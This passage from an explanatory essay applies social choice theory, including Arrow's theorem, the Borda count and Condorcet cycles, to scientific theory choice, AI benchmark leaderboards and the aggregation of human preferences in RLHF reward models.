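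Another option is to accept a proposition only if it has a large enough majority. If there are k questions, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k prevents contradictions because some person must then accept everything the group accepts. The quotas for rankings work for the same reason. The court has three questions, so it would need more than two thirds. With three judges this means unanimity, so the court reaches no judgment on anything. List and Pettit think a group that could act only on such wide agreement would usually be paralysed.

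With nine judges, the threshold is seven. Suppose seven accept that the contract was valid and seven accept that there was a breach, but only five accept both. If the court also accepts whatever follows from its judgments, it must find the defendant liable with five votes, although it required seven for each premise. If it doesn't, it accepts both premises but not the conclusion that follows from them.

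### The nearest consistent judgments

The last approach is to choose the consistent judgment set that is closest to the judges' own. Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief merging and the discursive dilemma*, argued that neither the premise-based nor the conclusion-based procedure is satisfactory, and adapted a method that computer scientists use to merge conflicting databases. The simplest version counts the questions on which two judgment sets differ and looks for the lowest total:

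| Possible result | Distance from judge 1 | From judge 2 | From judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, breach, liable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Valid, no breach, not liable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Not valid, breach, not liable | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not valid, no breach, not liable | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The majority's answers have a total of only 3, but they are inconsistent, so the court can't choose them. Three results tie at 4, and they differ on whether the defendant is liable. The method therefore gives up independence and still doesn't settle the verdict unless the court adds a tie-breaking rule.

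Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins objected in 2012 that this method can count one disagreement twice. Judges 1 and 3 both think the contract was valid. They disagree about liability only because they disagree about the breach, but the table shows this as two differences. Duddy and Piggins instead count the smallest number of coherent changes that turn one judgment set into the other. If changing a premise and anything that follows from it counts as one change, the totals become 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the defendant is liable. Here, their correction gives the same answer as voting on the premises.

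Without such a correction, the verdict can depend on how the agenda is worded. Suppose the judges must also say whether the defendant owes damages, which he does exactly when he is liable, so their answers add no information about their views. The totals are then 6, 5, 5 and 6, and both of the closest results clear him.

Choosing the result with the fewest differences is called the Kemeny rule when it is applied to rankings. John Kemeny proposed the rule in 1959, and it picks the ranking that contradicts people's preferences between pairs of alternatives as few times as possible. Finding that ranking can take a lot of computation when there are many alternatives, as can finding the closest judgments on a large agenda. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one way to reduce the work is to consider only judgment sets that somebody submitted. The group then adopts the views of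 its most representative member, who may be a different person each time.

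## Does the theorem apply to criteria instead of people?

Someone who is choosing a flat alone has no other people's preferences to combine, but the flats may still rank differently by rent, size and commuting time:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €800 | 45 m² | 30 minutes |
| B | €900 | 65 m² | 40 minutes |
| C | €1,000 | 55 m² | 20 minutes |

Flat A is cheaper than flat B and has a shorter commute. Flat B is cheaper and larger than flat C. Flat C is larger than flat A and has a shorter commute. Anyone who always prefers the flat that is better on more criteria therefore has cyclic preferences, for the same reason that Condorcet's three voters do as a group.

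Experiments had found cycles like this in people's choices between pairs of options. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) attributed them to the number of criteria people use. Utilities are numbers, so they can't represent a cycle, and May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory does not describe people's preferences even approximately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took Arrow's theorem as a reason to expect intransitive preferences when criteria "pull in different directions". If he was right, Arrow's assumption that each person has a coherent ranking is in doubt.

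Arrow applied his framework to industrial decisions in a 1986 book with Hervé Raynaud, and others have applied it to engineering design. Each criterion takes the place of a person, so a profile contains one ranking for each criterion.

### Which reasons survive the change?

The proof works for any rankings, wherever they come from. But we need to ask again why a rule should meet each condition.

Social ordering becomes easier to defend. Buchanan objected that a society is not a person and so need not have coherent preferences, but this objection doesn't apply to one person choosing a flat. Weak Pareto also seems safe as long as the list of criteria is complete. A flat that is cheaper, larger and closer to work than another could still be worse if it is damp and the list omits damp. The case for IIA is about as strong as before, and so is the objection that a third alternative may show how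 large the difference between the other two is.

Non-dictatorship loses its original justification when it is applied to criteria. It is unfair for one person to override everybody else, but nobody is wronged if rent overrides size. We can still reject such a rule because we care about size too.

We also have less reason to give every criterion an equal vote, as majority rule does, than to give every person one, because people are already separate and we choose how to divide criteria. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, Copernicus's astronomy used simpler mathematics than Ptolemy's, but predicting a planet's position took just as much work. If we count these as two kinds of simplicity, simplicity gets two votes instead of one.

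Most of the debate is about unrestricted domain, and it started with the question of how scientists choose between theories.

### Too many rules for choosing a theory, or none?

Kuhn argued in 1977 that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists who agree on these criteria can weight them differently and rationally choose different theories. Kuhn therefore said that theory choice has no unique algorithm, meaning that many are acceptable and nothing singles one out.

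Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, pointed out that Arrow's theorem may rule out any acceptable algorithm for choosing between theories. If each criterion ranks the theories and a rule must combine the rankings, all of Arrow's conditions look reasonable, but no rule can satisfy them all when there are three or more theories.

Kuhn's own examples have only two theories, such as oxygen and phlogiston, but this does little to avoid the theorem because scientists often compare more than two. For instance, they may ask whether x causes y, y causes x, or something else causes both.

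An empiricist might accept a dictator and let fit with the data decide every comparison except ties, which simplicity would break. With more than two criteria, the empiricist would also have to decide which one breaks ties first. This rule satisfies all the other conditions. But real data contain random errors, and a complicated theory can fit those errors, which makes its predictions worse. Scientists therefore have to balance fit against simplicity even if they only want accurate predictions.

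### Criteria that can rank the alternatives in only one way

Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that the theorem does not apply to moral values. A person might have had different preferences about the same alternatives, but a moral value can rank given alternatives in only one way, so there is no reason to require a rule that would still work if that ranking were different.

In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) makes a similar point about theories. Different data would change which theory fits best, but not which is simplest. Even the ranking by fit can't vary freely. Every straight line is a parabola with the coefficient of x² set to zero, so the best parabola always fits the data at least as well as the best line.

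These limits exclude most profiles. Seven theories can be weakly ordered in 47,293 ways, so with two criteria, unrestricted domain requires a rule to handle more than 2.2 billion profiles. Morreau describes a simplified model of science in which theories and data are both sets of possible worlds. In this model, at most 511 profiles can arise for seven theories.

Replying in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) largely accepts that the simplicity ranking is fixed, although he notes that it is hard to say how much a theory could change and still be the same theory. But Arrow's proof needs far fewer profiles than the unrestricted domain condition allows, so an impossibility might remain. Okasha did not know whether it does in general when one criterion's ranking is fixed and the other's can vary, but John Weymark had shown him that Arrow's other conditions are then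 compatible if neither criterion produces ties.

Suppose A is simpler than B, and B is simpler than C, while accuracy can rank the three in any way. One rule that works puts A first and ranks B and C by accuracy. Weak Pareto holds because no theory is both simpler and more accurate than A. IIA holds because the rule always uses the same criterion for a given pair. Neither criterion is a dictator, since C can rank above B despite being less simple, and A stays above B even when B is more accurate.

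This is a poor way to do science, because no amount of accuracy can displace the simplest theory. Weymark also proved that every rule for this case has a similar defect. Among any three theories, a single criterion always decides the ranking of at least one pair.

### When the choice has to be principled

The rule above compares A with B by simplicity but B with C by accuracy. We might object that this violates neutrality, which requires a rule to treat two pairs alike when they compare in the same way on every criterion.

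Morreau shows that the impossibility can then return through a variant of the single-profile theorems. His example has twelve theories in four sets of three:

- In the first set, all three theories are equally simple.
- In the second, two are equally simple and the third is less simple.
- In the third, one is simpler than the other two, which are equal.
- In the fourth, no two are equally simple.

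Depending on the data, the theories in each set can rank by fit in any of the 13 possible ways. No single set has every combination of a simplicity ranking and a fit ranking, but every combination occurs in some set. Neutrality lets us apply a result from one set to the others, so the usual kind of proof works. Any neutral rule that satisfies social ordering and weak Pareto makes one criterion a dictator.

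Neutrality may be too strict for science as a whole. Morreau sees no reason why simplicity should matter as much in ecology as in physics. Within one field, though, scientists would probably want to compare similar theories in the same way. Morreau leaves open whether any real field has theories as varied as those in his example.

### Scores with a natural zero

Okasha's own way out is to use more than rankings. In Bayesian reasoning, each theory has a prior probability (how plausible it was before the evidence) and a likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true). Multiplying the two gives an overall ranking:

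| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| T2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

T2 comes out ahead. If T1's likelihood were 0.3, its product would be 0.18 and T1 would win, although it would still have the higher prior and the lower likelihood. A rule that satisfies Arrow's IIA can't distinguish these two cases, because each criterion ranks T1 and T2 the same way in both. The Bayesian rule can, and it still compares T1 and T2 without using the scores of any other theory.

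For criteria that aren't probabilities, a weaker kind of measurement can be enough to avoid the impossibility. Sen showed that the impossibility remains if each criterion has its own scale with an arbitrary zero and unit. Kai-yuen Tsui and Weymark proved in 1997 that it disappears if only the unit is arbitrary and scores can't be negative. We can then rank theories by the product of their scores, as before. If we measure accuracy in different units, every theory's product changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

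When both criteria have a natural zero, percentage differences are meaningful even if the criteria's units are unrelated. If T1 has 10 percent less scope than T2 but is 15 percent more accurate, the product of its scope and accuracy is 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035 times T2's, so T1 ranks higher.

This solution works best in statistics, where researchers can count a model's adjustable parameters and measure its errors. But it is hard to see what it would mean for one theory to be 15 percent more fruitful than another. Jacob Stegenga objected that scientists can seldom compare criteria in the way the solution requires. Okasha replied that he and Stegenga mostly agree, because he had claimed only that it works in some cases.

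Another proposal is to grade theories instead of measuring them, as *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* suggests. Boyer Kassem (2026) also applies grades to this problem in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. To combine grades from different criteria, we have to decide whether a "good" for simplicity is worth as much as a "good" for accuracy.

Even where richer information is available, we face Kuhn's problem again. We could multiply the scores, add them or give one of them extra weight, and Arrow's conditions don't determine which method to use.

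### Combining different kinds of evidence

Stegenga argued in 2013 that the theorem also limits how we can combine evidence. Laboratory experiments and population studies, for example, may support different rankings of the same hypotheses. Hurley's objection has less force here, because an experiment could have had a different result and so favoured a different hypothesis.

Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer replied in 2020 with another argument that the rankings can't vary freely. They rely on confirmational holism, the view that evidence tests a hypothesis only together with many background assumptions. Philosophers usually see this as a difficulty, the Duhem problem, because a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cresto and Tajer argue that holism restricts the possible profiles in a way that blocks Stegenga's conclusion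 and makes it possible to combine the evidence. A restriction blocks that conclusion only if it excludes the profiles that lead to the impossibility, so the dispute is also about which profiles are excluded.

### Leaderboards for AI models

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests, and often combine several measures into one ranking. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a Condorcet cycle among three older language models answering questions on formal logic:

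| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The data come from HELM, a project that records several measures for each model, and cover MMLU, a set of questions in 57 subjects. The researchers found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects by trying different sets of three measures.

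Many leaderboards avoid cycles by averaging each model's ranks, which is equivalent to the Borda count. The order of two models can then depend on a third. Suppose models A, B, D and E rank ADEB on accuracy and BADE on both time and length. We then add model C, which is the least accurate of all but comes second on time and length:

| | A's ranks | A's total | B's ranks | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
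| Without C | 1, 2, 2 | 5 | 4, 1, 1 | 6 |
| With C | 1, 3, 3 | 7 | 4, 1, 1 | 6 |

The lower total wins, so adding C puts B ahead of A, although A and B have not changed. In the HELM data on world history, adding Llama-2 to fifteen more accurate models moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

They argue that unrestricted domain is unreasonable for benchmarks, because measures are related to each other in systematic ways. Hurley's argument would not be enough here, since accuracy can rank the same models differently in logic and in history. So they tested whether the actual rankings satisfied any of three conditions that rule out majority cycles. The first is single-peakedness. The other two are:

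- Group separability: we can divide any set of three or more models into two groups so that each measure puts one whole group above the other. The measures can disagree about which group is better.
- Distance restriction: any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

Condorcet's profile violates both. Each alternative comes between the other two in one of the rankings, so the alternatives can't be divided into groups as group separability requires, and any two of the rankings disagree about two pairs. Like single-peakedness, group separability guarantees an ordering only when the number of measures is odd.

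The main test paired each of 83 sets of models with each of 42 sets of three to six measures, giving 3,486 combinations. In 46.5 percent of the combinations, at least one condition held in all 57 subjects. Majority rule gave a coherent ranking in about 94 percent of the individual cases, compared with 67 percent for random rankings.

These figures partly reflect the choice of measures. Four of the six measures are versions of accuracy that differ in how strictly they check the wording of an answer, while the other two are time and length. With three measures at a time, the results were:

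| Measures | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Coherent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

Majority rule almost never produces a cycle when most of the measures are nearly the same. When they measure three different things, it cycles in about 19 percent of cases, and measures that differ are the ones we most need a way to combine. A benchmark designer could prevent nearly all the cycles by adding a second version of accuracy, but accuracy would then have two of the three or four votes.

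A coherent ranking can also depend on which questions the benchmark includes. The researchers repeatedly resampled the questions and recalculated accuracy, time and length. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87 percent of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76 percent.

The conditions guarantee a coherent majority ranking, but a ranking can be coherent without them. On OpenML, another collection of benchmark data, only 4 of 80 datasets met one of the conditions, but 40 had a coherent majority ranking. In another 21, one model beat all the others. If no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues suggest using the top cycle as a shortlist and choosing from it according to the purpose, for example by accuracy. Under this procedure, adding a model never reverses the majority result between two others, but it can create a cycle, so the checks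 have to be repeated each time.

### Agents with several objectives

An AI agent that plans deliveries might have to consider speed, cost and safety. If it has only the rankings of the possible plans on each objective, its designer faces Arrow's problem. The designer also has Arrow's original reason for wanting a wide domain, because the agent needs a rule before anyone knows what situations it will meet. For example, the fastest route may change from day to day.

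A strict order of priority avoids the problem by making one objective a dictator. If safety comes first, cost matters only when two plans are equally safe. This may be acceptable for objectives even though it would be unfair to people. However, a tiny difference in estimated safety would outweigh any difference in cost, so if the estimates contain errors, the agent could pay a lot for a difference that isn't real. A scientist who always prefers the theory with the closest fit runs a similar risk.

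The theorem doesn't apply if the designer can say how much of one objective is worth a given amount of another. Suppose plan X takes 20 minutes and costs €6, while plan Y takes 10 minutes and costs €9. If a minute of delay is worth 50 cents, X costs €16 in total and Y costs €14, so the agent should choose Y. At 20 cents a minute the totals are €10 and €11, so it should choose X. Either rate gives a coherent ranking of any number of plans, and adding another plan never changes the order of these two.

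Numerical scores are not enough without such a rate. Suppose the designer instead scaled each objective from 0 to 1 over the available plans, as relative utilitarianism does with people's utilities. A very slow plan that the agent would never choose could then make the difference between 10 and 20 minutes almost irrelevant.

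## Which of Arrow's conditions does preference training of AI models break?

Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model that gives every response a score, with higher scores for responses people tended to pick. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

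The people who compare responses, called raters, often disagree, and the reward model turns their choices into a single ranking. It is therefore an aggregation rule, with raters as the voters and possible responses as the alternatives.

Developers usually fit the rewards with the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x) is the reward of response x, the model assumes that a rater prefers x to y with probability

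σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 percent probability of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 percent probability. The formula treats disagreement between raters as random noise around one shared scale, even if two groups of raters consistently want different things.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

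Let p(x, y) be the share of raters who prefer x to y. Suppose that there is plenty of data, that raters compare every pair equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any number. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, which minimises the loss

L = −Σ p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum covers all ordered pairs. If we increase r(x) slightly, L changes at a rate equal to the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y) over all other responses y. At the minimum this rate is zero, so for every x

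Σ p(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)), summing over y.

Dividing the left side by the number of other responses gives x's Borda score, the average share of raters who prefer x to another response. This score gives the same ranking as Borda points, because a rater gives x one point for each response they rank below x. Adding one half to both sides, as if x also tied with itself, makes the right side the same increasing function of r(x) for every response. A response therefore has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

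Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation back to Zermelo. The result also holds if developers add the usual small penalty for large rewards, which ensures that a best fit exists.

Here is an example with three responses:

| Profile | 60% of raters | 40% of raters | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
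|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ABC | BCA | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Second | ACB | BCA | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the first profile, B gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. If we set C's reward to zero, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The model therefore predicts that only 42 percent of raters prefer A to B. This error comes from fitting B's strong results against C.

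In the second profile, the larger group has swapped B and C, and A now gets the highest reward. Nobody has changed how they rank A against B, so the rule violates IIA. Like any Borda count, the rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions, at least in this idealised setting. In particular, the rewards are numbers, so they always give an ordering.

Training the language model can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the training fully succeeds, the probability of each response is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr(x)), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the three responses were equally likely at first and β is 10, the trained model gives B about 95 percent of the time in the first profile and A about 93 percent of the time in the second.

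Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also have the same reason to lie as voters under the Borda count. If the larger group's true ranking is ABC, its members can get A to win by claiming to prefer C to B.

### Strength of preference

The rewards needn't reflect average utility, even though they look like utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers each of these users' utility by one unit and raises each low-income student's by 20. If 80 percent of users have high incomes, including the information raises average utility by 3.2 units, but 80 percent of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

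They also tested the difference in a small simulation, where the alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued a number below 0.8 at the number itself. For higher numbers, half the population had a utility of twice the number and the other half had a utility of zero. The alternative 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than 0.79 (0.9 against 0.79), but a lower Borda score (0.5 against 0.89), because half the population puts it at the bottom. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda scores.

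More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even with two raters, two responses and unlimited comparisons, any method of fitting rewards can produce rewards arbitrarily far from the raters' average.

### Near-duplicate responses

A Borda score depends on which other responses are in the comparison. In RLHF, these are often samples from a language model, which may produce one answer in many slightly different wordings. Suppose three out of ten raters rank the responses ABC, three rank them ACB and four rank them BCA. We then add two paraphrases of C, and raters are equally likely to choose any version of C over another:

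| Responses | Score of A | Score of B | Score of each version of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| A, B and three versions of C | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.425 |

B overtakes A because 70 percent of raters prefer B to C, while only 60 percent prefer A to C, and C now counts three times. The paraphrases give no new information about what the raters want, and somebody could add them deliberately to help B.

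Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-duplicate of a response hardly changes the existing rewards and the two similar responses get nearly the same reward. They proved that standard reward fitting is not robust in this sense and proposed a repair. It treats all possible responses as points in a space, with similar responses close together, and weights each sampled response by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other sampled response. The fitting then multiplies each comparison's importance by the weights of both responses.

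If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, the three versions of C share C's third. The weighted scores of A and B are then about 0.60 and 0.55, as they were before we added the paraphrases. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted method is robust to near-duplicates as long as raters' rewards change gradually from one response to a similar one. They also tried both methods on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the raters. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones.

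The repair depends on how we measure similarity. Two responses that differ by a single "not" may have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings. Halpern and colleagues note that developers must specify when responses count as close, though they no longer have to find duplicates. Weighting also doesn't restore IIA. If the three responses in the first example are equally distinct, they get equal weights, and the larger group can still reverse the order of A and B by swapping B and C in its ranking.

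### When a reward model violates Pareto

Real reward models use one formula for all responses so that they can also score responses nobody has compared, which means the rewards can't be set separately. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which describe each response by a list of features and compute its reward as a weighted sum of those features. The paper proves that such a model can rank x below y even though every rater prefers x to y. This can happen even if each rater's own ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features.

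*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the problem using a simpler case, with only one rater but a limit on the size of the reward model's weights. Suppose the rater gives detail a weight of 0.5 and accuracy a weight of 1, but the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the rater | Fitted reward |
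|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers C to B, but the reward model ranks B above C. The model puts almost all its weight on detail because A differs from B and C mainly in detail, and a large weight on detail lets it predict the two comparisons that involve A with more confidence. B and C are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds little to the loss. Weights in the rater's own proportions would get all three comparisons right, but would raise the total loss from 1.34 to 1.68.

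With several raters, the problem can arise without an explicit limit on the weights, because disagreement among the raters keeps the weights small. A large difference in reward fits one group's choices better and the other group's worse. In the counterexample from Ge and colleagues, two groups rank three responses in opposite orders. Each response also has a near-copy. Everyone prefers one of the copies to its original, but the best-fitting reward model ranks that original above its copy.

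The model in this counterexample also fails pairwise majority consistency, which requires a reward model to return the majority ranking whenever one exists and the model can express it. Here the model doesn't return the larger group's ranking, which is the majority ranking. The theorem covers a broad class of convex loss functions, so replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with another standard one doesn't fix the problem.

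A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee the Pareto condition either. Hollender and Kraiczy found similar failures for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters are suitably bounded. Three raters and two features are enough to produce these failures. But the proofs construct responses that defeat a model of a given size, so a larger model might handle the same responses correctly.

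Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward model satisfies Pareto if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point in every direction equally often. This prevents a feature such as level of detail from dominating the fit, but the model can still violate majority consistency.

These theorems don't show how often actual reward models violate Pareto. Large groups of raters also rarely agree completely, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation then means a response can be worse on every principle and still get a higher reward. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a way to fit linear reward models that produced fewer violations of Pareto and majority consistency than the Bradley–Terry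 method.

### One label for each pair

The Borda result assumes that the training data preserve the share of raters who preferred each response in a pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice for each pair. A 51 percent majority then counts as much as a unanimous one, and the fitted rewards follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat.

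In the first example, A beats both B and C by majority vote, so it now ranks first instead of B. A also ranks first in the second profile. But this rule violates IIA too. In Condorcet's profile (ABC, BCA, CAB), each response beats one other, so all three get the same reward. If the second rater changes BCA to BAC and the third changes CAB to ABC, A ranks above B, although no rater has changed which of those two they prefer.

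Developers may also ask only one rater about each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF then satisfies pairwise majority consistency. This holds for the recorded labels because a single label is always unanimous, so an unrestricted reward model again ranks responses by their number of wins.

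The labels may not match what most raters think, however. Suppose we draw a new rater at random for each pair in the first example. B is certain to beat C, and A has a 60 percent chance of beating each of the others:

| A against B | A against C | Probability | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | A wins | 36% | A |
| A wins | C wins | 24% | three-way tie |
| B wins | A wins | 24% | B |
| B wins | C wins | 16% | B |

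B therefore comes first with probability 40 percent and A with probability 36 percent, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. If each response is compared with many others, by a new random rater each time, its share of wins will usually be close to its Borda score.

### Are cycles almost certain?

No set of rewards can match a majority cycle. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Predicting the first two shares correctly requires A's reward to be about 0.69 above B's, and B's to be about 0.69 above C's. A's reward is then about 1.39 above C's, but predicting the third share correctly requires it to be about 0.69 below. The best fit gives all three the same reward.

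A less precise reward model can hide such a cycle by treating two of the responses as identical, while a more precise one distinguishes more responses but encounters more cycles. In experiments with data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of precision.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100 percent exponentially fast. This requires several assumptions:

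- There are at least three raters, each with a strict ranking of all the responses.
- The rankings are random and come from what they call a Luce model, which includes the case where all rankings are equally likely.
- The number of responses keeps growing.

The result requires the number of responses to grow, although Dong and colleagues describe it as if the number of raters had to. With thousands of possible responses, there are billions of sets of three in which a cycle could occur. A cycle among bad responses may not matter much if everyone agrees on the best one.

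Liu and colleagues also show that, under similar assumptions, the probability that some response beats all the others by majority vote approaches zero as the number of responses grows. With three raters, this probability falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses. But both results depend on how the raters' rankings vary. If an odd number of raters have single-peaked preferences on the same line, for example from brief to detailed, there is no majority cycle however many responses there are.

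Liu and colleagues say that a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, some set of rewards agrees with every majority, but standard training may not find it. In the first example, the majorities rank the responses ABC, but the fitted rewards rank them BAC.

### Does Arrow's theorem rule out democratic alignment?

Mishra (2023) argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that Arrow's theorem prevents developers from using RLHF to align AI systems while respecting democratic norms. He concludes that no unique voting rule can achieve this while treating all raters equally.

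Arrow's theorem applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) even though rewards are numbers, because the only inputs are people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers who want to keep Arrow's other conditions therefore have to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

Raters can still have equal influence. The idealised Bradley–Terry method uses only the share of raters who prefer each response, so swapping two raters' rankings does not change the result. Mishra says that a truly democratic procedure gives all raters the same weight. The Borda count does that, although it violates IIA, because IIA does not require raters to be treated equally.

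Arrow's theorem also says nothing about uniqueness, and Maskin's conditions do single out one rule, the Borda count.

Mishra illustrates the choice between voting rules with these rankings, where 1, 2 and 3 are possible outputs:

| 30% of raters | 45% of raters | 25% of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 |

He says that plurality rule selects output 1 and majority rule selects output 2. But output 2 wins under plurality rule because it has the most first places, and majority rule gives a cycle: 55 percent prefer 1 to 2, 75 percent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 percent prefer 3 to 1. He may have swapped the two results, since his description of majority rule mentions "ranked choice". Ranked choice would eliminate output 3, which has the fewest first places, and output 1 would then beat output 2 by 55 percent to 45.

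Even with this correction, different rules choose different outputs. The Borda scores are 0.425, 0.6 and 0.475, so a Bradley–Terry reward model would favour output 2, while the runoff chooses output 1. This disagreement supports Mishra's recommendation that developers disclose which rule they use, but it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem.

Mishra's other argument relies on a theorem by Sen. Sen proved that no rule can both respect unanimity and let at least two people each decide a private matter for every profile of preferences. Mishra concludes that any AI trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some way. But the theorem only guarantees a conflict at some profiles. If all users want the same response, for example, no one's preference has to be overridden.

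His example doesn't produce the conflict either. Two raters consider three statements about a political party: it is fascist (1), it is not fascist (2), or the matter is complicated (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values favour 3 over 1 and 2 over 3, which leads to an inconsistency. But the system can choose statement 2, which is consistent with both judgments, and no other statement is better for both raters. To get Sen's conflict, rater B would have to rank the statements 1, 2, 3. Both raters would then prefer 1 to 2, completing a cycle.

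## Which routes are open to an AI that serves many users?

An AI system doesn't always have to combine its users' preferences. If one user likes brief answers, another likes long ones, and the choice affects nobody else, the system can give each of them what they want. Arrow's problem arises only when one decision has to apply to several people.

### When does one answer have to serve everyone?

Halpern and colleagues describe personalisation methods that treat each user as having their own reward function. Few users supply enough data to train a separate reward model, so these methods share most of the model across users. For example, they may learn a few common components, such as brevity or humour, and use a handful of a user's choices to estimate how much weight that user gives to each.

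Some decisions remain collective:

- Shared defaults. A system has to answer a new user's first message before it knows what she likes.
- Refusals. Whether to help someone write malware can't depend only on what that person wants.
- Effects on third parties. A false story about a neighbour harms the neighbour, who may never use the system.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from everyone a system affects and add that someone may have to speak for small children and animals. How far to personalise a system is also a collective decision. Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting to each user can reinforce her existing views and narrow the information she sees.

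Even a shared decision may not require a ranking. For a contested question, Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a few answers that together represent what people want and listing them all in one response. This doesn't work for deciding whether to refuse a request, because a system can't both give instructions and withhold them.

### What can a sample of opinions settle?

For shared decisions, developers can ask only some of the people about some of the questions. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, models the data as randomly drawn pairs of a person and an issue. The rule must decide every issue, including those nobody was asked about, and can choose only certain combinations of answers, such as those a language model can produce.

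If each issue has two possible outcomes, we can score a combination by how often it matches a random person's opinion on a random issue. Qiu proves that the combination that best fits a large enough sample is very likely to score within 2ε of the best one available. The required sample size grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as much data. It also grows with the model's flexibility, measured by the largest number of issues on which the model could produce every possible pattern of answers.

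With three or more outcomes per issue, the impossibility returns. If every combination of collective rankings is available, no rule based on such samples satisfies probabilistic versions of Pareto and IIA together with a condition on convergence. A second theorem covers restricted sets of combinations, where the impossibility comes from a cyclic structure in at least one issue. Developers can therefore use more data to learn what people think, but not to determine how to combine their opinions.

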